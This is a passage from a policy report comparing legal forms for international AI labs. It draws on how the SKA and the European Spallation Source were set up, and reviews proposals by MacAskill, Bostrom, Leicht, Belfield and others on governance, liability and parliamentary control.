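| ITER | Treaty organization | November 2001, official negotiations open | October 2007 | 5 years 11 months |
| SKA Observatory | Treaty organization | October 2013, committee recommends a treaty | January 2021 | 7 years 3 months |
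| EuroHPC | Joint Undertaking | January 2018, Commission proposal | November 2018 | 10 months |
| SKA Organisation | Company backed by public bodies | April 2011, partners create a founding board | November 2011 | About 8 months |

Each treaty organization took more than four years to set up, while the other two bodies each took less than a year. Five cases are far too few for an average, and the choice of starting date can change the result a lot. For example, ITER's set-up time would be almost 22 years if counted from 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to Ronald Reagan.

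The two SKA rows are the most useful comparison because they concern the same telescope and many of the same countries, but the company and the treaty had different tasks. According to ASTRON's *International partners join forces for SKA telescope* (2011), the company's founders planned to spend €69 million on detailed design. The treaty's negotiators had to settle who would pay for construction and operation over several decades. Governments tend to choose treaties for their largest and longest commitments, which would take time to negotiate under any legal form.

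Parliaments caused less of the delay than one might expect. The dates in SKAO's *History of the SKA project* allow a breakdown of the 87 months:

- 24 months from the recommendation to the first negotiations;
- 31 months of negotiations, until the text was final;
- 10 months before the signing ceremony;
- 22 months until enough countries had ratified and the treaty took effect.

If the governments had applied the treaty provisionally from the day they signed it, as European XFEL's members did, they would have saved at most a quarter of the time. Founders who want to move quickly would gain more time by starting negotiations sooner and giving the lawyers a shorter text.

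Work can also start before an organization legally exists. CERN's founders set up a provisional council in 1952, and digging began near Geneva in May 1954, four months before its founding convention took effect.

### The Square Kilometre Array: a company for design, a treaty for construction

The SKA's backers founded their company to choose the telescope's site, design the telescope and find a permanent form of governance. SKAO records that the project office had only 11 staff at the time. The company did not have to wait for a treaty to start this work. In 2012 the partners chose sites in both South Africa and Australia, and the next year international groups of engineers began the detailed design.

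In October 2013 a committee of the company's board recommended a treaty organization. According to SKAO's *The makings of an international science organisation*, the committee chose this form because the telescope was international and would operate for more than 50 years. The project also wanted to move equipment, money and people across borders more easily. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (2019) also cites tax immunity, which would let the partners' contributions pay for the telescope instead of becoming tax revenue for the host country.

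In Science|Business' *Global governing body created for Square Kilometre Array* (2019), the company's deputy director general, Alistair McPherson, said the treaty would ensure that the project was "not subject to annual spending reviews". That was optimistic, given that Congress had cut US funding for ITER despite a treaty.

The change of form may have delayed construction. The telescope's design passed its final overall review in December 2019. The team planned for the new organization's council to first meet in June 2020, but it didn't meet until February 2021. The council approved construction in June 2021, 18 months after the design review. Some of that time went into reviewing the construction plans, and the pandemic probably slowed ratification. If an AI lab's founders waited 18 months after approving a computer's design to buy its chips, they would have to redesign the computer.

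Transferring a working company's staff, assets and finances to a treaty organization was also unfamiliar legal work. Theunis Kotze, the company's in-house legal expert, told SKAO that "there was no book to refer to". In *SKA Status*, Schinckel (2021) gave 1 May 2021 as the date for the transfer, more than three months after the new organization came into existence.

Converting an AI lab would raise a harder problem, because a company can cause damage before it becomes an organization with immunity. The organization's founders should promise in the treaty that it will take over the company's liabilities and waive immunity for claims that arose before the conversion. Otherwise, a hospital with a strong case against the company could be unable to sue the new organization, while the company would have no assets left to pay the claim.

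### The European Spallation Source: building before the partners joined

The European Spallation Source (ESS), a research centre in Lund that will use neutrons to study materials, started construction before it changed form. It had been a secretariat at Lund University until the Swedish government turned it into a company in April 2010. According to ESS's *European Spallation Source becomes public limited company*, the government announced and founded the company on the same day. It took over the staff and the project on 1 July. Sweden held 75% of the shares and Denmark 25%, according to ESS's history of the project.

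The two host governments then spent four years securing promises from other countries. By July 2014 they had enough political and financial commitments to begin, according to NMI3's *The Construction of ESS is Underway* (2014), and they broke ground in September. The project became an ERIC, the EU's legal form for shared research facilities, on 31 August 2015, almost a year after construction started. Two governments willing to go first could therefore start a €1.8 billion project before their partners had joined its permanent legal body.

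The company had an obvious weakness as a permanent legal form, because Sweden and Denmark owned all of it while many other countries were supposed to help pay. ESS's *The European Spallation Source Changes Legal Status as the First ERIC* explained that the new form would let member countries help govern ESS and contribute directly to its financing. A Danish official, Fredrik Melander, said in Uniavisen's *ESS neutron facility gets new European status* that more countries could now provide the necessary money. But the partners had made their main commitments before the change, so a promise of membership may have been enough to persuade them.

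The transfer seems to have been simple for outsiders. Suppliers kept their contracts on the same terms, with the new consortium as the other party. ESS (2017) also told them that the consortium was liable for its debts and had no immunity from insolvency proceedings or asset seizure. The consortium has legal personality in every EU country, so CFG was wrong to reject the ERIC for not being a legal entity. A conversion like this would be much safer than the SKA's for people who might have a claim against an AI lab.

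ESS still had practical problems after it changed legal form. The project could now write its own procurement rules and was exempt from value-added tax (VAT), but partner countries had promised about 35% of the construction cost as equipment and labour instead of cash. Weeks, Gunsenheimer and Peťková (2018), in *ERIC Risk and Opportunity Plan*, reported that institutes making this equipment did not know whether they had to pay VAT to their own suppliers. Two and a half years after the conversion, this uncertainty had already affected the schedule. Governments that plan to give the European Future AI Lab computing time instead of money should settle the tax treatment before they sign.

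An ERIC can set its own salaries, but Weeks and colleagues found that Swedish tax rules and limits on temporary contracts still made it harder to attract highly qualified staff. Host countries could exempt an AI lab from such rules under any of the three legal forms, and the lab would have the most bargaining power before it chose its site.

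## Which legal form AI lab proposals choose, and why

Nobody has built a lab to any of the published designs, so the proposals show how people reason about legal form, not which form works. Most proposals favor a form that would get the lab started quickly or keep it under control. They contain very little about outsiders whom the lab might harm.

### A treaty organization that sells shares

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found an intergovernmental organization by treaty. Unlike CERN, it would sell equity. Later investors,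 including companies and individuals, could buy up to 23% in stages to help pay for successive training runs, but only countries would have votes. The organization would own the models and hire companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop them.

MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. Members would promise to ban very large training runs outside the project unless the project approves them. A treaty suits that promise well, because shareholders in a company cannot bind the other AI developers in their countries.

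Private equity in a treaty organization is unusual, but the Bank for International Settlements in Basel had private shareholders without votes until 2001, when the bank forced them to sell. Some objected to the price, and a tribunal in The Hague made the bank pay about 50% more. The bank's founding documents allowed shareholders to take the dispute to that tribunal. MacAskill's draft treaty has no such provision, and no clause on immunity, courts or liability.

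The missing clauses matter more because outside companies would do the work. After an accident, a hospital could probably sue the contractor under ordinary law, but the organization would own the model and perhaps hold most of the money. A sensible contractor would demand that the organization agree to cover such claims, and the treaty would have to establish whether member governments guarantee that agreement. Without a clause on immunity, the organization's protection from lawsuits would also vary with each country's law.

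MacAskill relies on hardware to restrain the host state. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights. These safeguards might stop the United States from taking over the project, but they would not compensate victims or give safety inspectors access to the building.

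The treaty would be interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Members could add liability rules at that point, but the riskiest years might already be over. MacAskill calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, so the gaps are probably not deliberate.

### Two plans that leave the form to the founders

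Tan and colleagues, who propose an "Airbus for AI", are clearer about which legal forms they distrust than which one they want. They think research consortia have the wrong incentives for making a product and too little access to capital. They expect a purely governmental lab to suffer from bureaucracy, but think a complicated public-private structure could be slow too. They want leaders who can make commercial decisions, no permanent national quotas, and a plan for closing the company if it fails to deliver.

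That last condition rules out a close copy of the original Airbus, because Georges Ville considered its legal form, the GIE, practically impossible to wind up. An ordinary company would be easier to close.

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues suggest that the national firms and laboratories in the venture could operate as public utilities. Each country might have a commission that limited prices and required independent safety audits. This would answer the question about regulators, but only for the national bodies. Tan and colleagues do not explain who would regulate the joint operation that trains the models, which courts could hear a claim against it, or who would pay for damage.

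They can postpone these questions because they want to start small. They estimate that ten people could build a first product in three months with about $150,000 of computing time. A contract between two labs would be enough for that. The partners would need a firmer structure before they trained a model that could do serious harm.

The other open-ended plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), leaves the choice of legal form to the founding members. Its 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The plan names CERN, Airbus, ITER, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project as precedents. These include treaty organizations and companies, as well as the Human Genome Project, which had no legal entity of its own, only funders and laboratories that coordinated their work.

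Some of their other preferences narrow the choice, though. They expect a frontier lab to rely more on trade secrets than on patents, which would conflict with a duty to publish like CERN's. They want member governments to oversee the lab's leaders but leave them operational autonomy, and they do not want the lab to have to pursue short-term profit for shareholders. A non-profit company under a treaty, like European XFEL, would fit these preferences well if the treaty allowed secrecy. They do not draw this conclusion themselves, and they leave the four questions about decisions, courts, damage and parliaments largely open.

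Leaving the legal form open may help governments agree on a purpose first, but a finance ministry can hardly judge a proposal without knowing whether its government's liability would be limited.

### Two security projects

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. Belfield argues that buying the companies outright would cost trillions of dollars and that seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. In a partnership, the companies would keep making profits and would cooperate willingly with the government. Allies would share the cost and contribute parts of the chip supply chain that the United States lacks.

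Belfield's main analogy is the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that produced the F-35. Partner governments signed a memorandum with the US Defense Department, which buys the aircraft from Lockheed Martin. The programme is not a separate legal person. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey said it had already paid about $1.4 billion. An ally joining an AI lab on similar terms should negotiate a refund clause.

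Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its allies, and wants an international agency to monitor the partnership and the bodies that distribute its models in each country. The proposal does not give courts and compensation similar treatment. If the lab followed the fighter programme's form, a hospital in Europe would have trouble suing the US government, because the American law that permits damage claims against the government excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The hospital could sue the contractor, but the contractor might reply that it had followed the government's specifications. Allied parliaments might also have nothing to ratify, since a memorandum is not normally a treaty.

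*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), uses a different security model. According to a summary published by the news site PYMNTS, the paper bases its governance design on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses, and discusses how to prevent leaks and respond to global security threats. The summary does not specify a legal form for the lab.

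Government agencies, universities and a private non-profit in Texas all run laboratories that meet the Biosafety Level 4 containment standard, so an AI lab could adopt similar rules under any legal form. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, an earlier CIGI paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, raises the possibility of a treaty protocol that would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint lab. Banning such AI elsewhere would require a treaty, but the lab could still be a company, as Urenco is.

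### A company that treasuries pay for

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes what a coalition of middle powers would need to reach the frontier. The lab would be organized like a private company, because no other structure has produced frontier models. Governments would pay most of the cost and own the result, which Leicht calls an "Airbus model of strategic ownership". They could sell some of their shares later.

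Leicht estimates spending of $500 billion over four years, hundreds of times the initial funding of the European Future AI Lab. About $65 billion of that would go to staff, including about 150 senior researchers paid $5–8 million a year each. Salaries this high are a strong argument for choosing a company over a treaty organization or a body under the EU's staff rules.

Leicht thinks private investors could not do this alone because capital markets in these countries are too shallow. Governments would also hesitate to fully support a speculative firm that was listed in one country and seemed to be chasing subsidies.

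Leicht's biggest worry about the coalition is that the United States would offer individual members a good deal to leave. Members should therefore commit most of their resources early, in a way they cannot easily reverse. A company has an advantage here over a treaty organization that collects contributions every year, because once a government has paid for its shares, its parliament cannot cut the money from next year's budget, the way Congress cut funding for ITER.

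The proposal is weaker on control. Each government would appoint a senior envoy to the lab as a liaison, separate from its technical work. Leicht does not say who could stop a dangerous training run. The lab would have sites in several cities, and the location of its base would be negotiated. It would still have to choose a home country, because even the EU's own form of company, which Airbus uses, has to register in one member state.

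Leicht doubts that governments will ever spend this much and thinks a cheaper lab that trails the frontier would not solve the problem. Abecassis and colleagues counter that a partnership would produce useful researchers, data and infrastructure even if it fell short. Founders can start with a modest non-profit and change its form later if Abecassis and colleagues are right, but if Leicht is right, founders need binding commitments from the start and a loose structure would waste their money.

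### Bostrom's case for widely owned private companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that one or more private companies should develop AGI, rather than a new state-led lab. He would encourage people, funds and governments around the world to buy shares in them. The companies' home country could still ban unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign owners to sell.

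Bostrom argues for a company partly because it could be set up faster. Company law already exists and courts know how to apply it, whereas a treaty organization would take years to negotiate and would be untested. Private investors would supply the money, and influential shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to oppose a government that tried to seize the company. Bostrom adds that a treaty lab with staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would be hard to defend against spies.

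He also claims that wide share ownership would be fairer than an American national project. He measures this by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. If the United States nationalized AI and every American owned an equal part, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 minus 0.042).

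A broad multinational lab does better under the same formula. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people. If their citizens owned the lab equally, the coefficient would be about 0.91, close to Bostrom's figure for shares. The seven countries behind the European Future AI Lab have only about 3%, which gives 0.97. Bostrom's fairness argument therefore counts against a national project or a small group of countries, but not against every treaty organization.

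#### The replies

Shares give a foreign government a claim on profits, but they do not guarantee access to the models. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar were already investors in Anthropic when the US directive of June 2026 led it to suspend two models, and their stakes did not keep the models available. Bostrom accepts that a home government might restrict exports, and that rivals might continue their own projects even if they owned shares. He suggests placing data centres abroad and giving several countries keys that could together shut the computers down. That would give foreign governments some leverage, but a shutdown would not restore their access. The lack of guaranteed access is the most damaging objection to shareholding for middle powers that want a lab because they fear being cut off.

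MacAskill replies that an international project is more likely than regulated private companies to have a monopoly, and so to have time to deal with safety problems, though he admits that it could concentrate power and reduce innovation. Bostrom answers that the home government could license a single company. That would give the company the same time, but it would put the world's only frontier lab under one country's law.

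Belfield objects that companies do not bear the full cost of the harm they cause. He compares private, national and allied projects, and ranks private ones last on legitimacy, security and safety, and first on feasibility. These rankings are only his judgement, but his point about costs is sound. Limited liability can make a reckless training run profitable for the owners, however widely the shares are sold.

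Bostrom's partial answer is that shareholders live in the world their company might damage and may care about more than dividends. The company could also become a public benefit corporation, an American form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Bostrom notes that foreign governments could sue if it neglected that purpose. Delaware law would require them to own enough shares first, but $2 million worth is enough in a large listed company. Winning would be much harder, because the law gives directors wide discretion if they are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

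Bostrom concedes that an Intelsat-style organization might seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and that the other members' profits would probably escape American tax. He also says governments could start with a company and add a treaty later, so his case against waiting for a treaty is much stronger than his case against ever having one.

### Research body, business or security project?

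The table leaves out the CIGI lab because the published summary does not give its legal form. The last column refers to the four questions: who decides, which courts and regulators have power, who pays for damage, and what parliaments control.

| Proposal | Legal form | Main reason for it | What the lab mainly is | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, for Forethought | Treaty organization with equity; companies do the development | Gives governments a shared monopoly that can slow down | Security project | Courts, damage, parliaments after ratification |
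| Tan and colleagues | Public-private company, structure open | Focuses on a product and avoids bureaucracy | Business | All four, though national regulators get a role |
| Abecassis and colleagues | None chosen | Leaves the choice to founding members | A mixture of all three | All four |
| Belfield | Public-private partnership led by the US government | Combines companies' expertise with allies' resources | Security project | Courts, damage, allied parliaments |
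| Leicht | State-funded company | Copies the only structure that has produced frontier models | Security project run as a business | Home country and its courts, damage, who can stop a run, parliaments |
| Bostrom | Private companies with worldwide shareholders | Uses existing law and private money | Business | Damage |

None of the six proposals appears to set a rule for who pays if the lab harms an outsider. Under Bostrom's proposal, the default would be limited liability. The others would need an explicit rule, or the default for their chosen legal form would apply.

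The proposals differ on legal form largely because they are for different kinds of lab. A good way to tell the labs apart is to ask what each would do with its first frontier model. A research body would normally publish its findings, a business would sell access, and a security project might let almost nobody use the model.

The research view is most common among people who invoke CERN. Frazier (2024) argues in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* that an international research body has the best chance of detecting AI's risks and finding its benefits. Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could arrange access to companies' models and compare their safety and biases. Such a lab would not need its own frontier model. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) considers basing a multilateral institute at an existing university. For work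 like this, a non-profit or an ERIC would often be enough, and a founding treaty would be hard to justify on legal grounds alone.

A business needs freedom to set salaries, raise capital and close failed projects, so Tan and colleagues, like Bostrom, naturally prefer companies. CFG wants commercial work as well as research, which helps explain why it chose a Joint Undertaking over CERN's form. A security project needs governments that can forbid things, and its best model may never earn money. It could still be a company, but governments would have to keep funding it, and its directors could not make the final decision on releases.

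The case for a treaty organization may be strongest when its members trust each other least. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the two countries should jointly back one lab. Neither country would be likely to accept a company registered in the other, because the other's courts and police could then gain access to the models. The lab would probably need a seat in a neutral country, immunity from that country's jurisdiction, and inspectors from both sides.

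A lab can also change category without anyone planning it. The European Future AI Lab is due to start as a research laboratory, but if one of its models turned out to be able to break into banks, its members would immediately want the controls of a security project. A duty to publish, like CERN's, would conflict with those controls.
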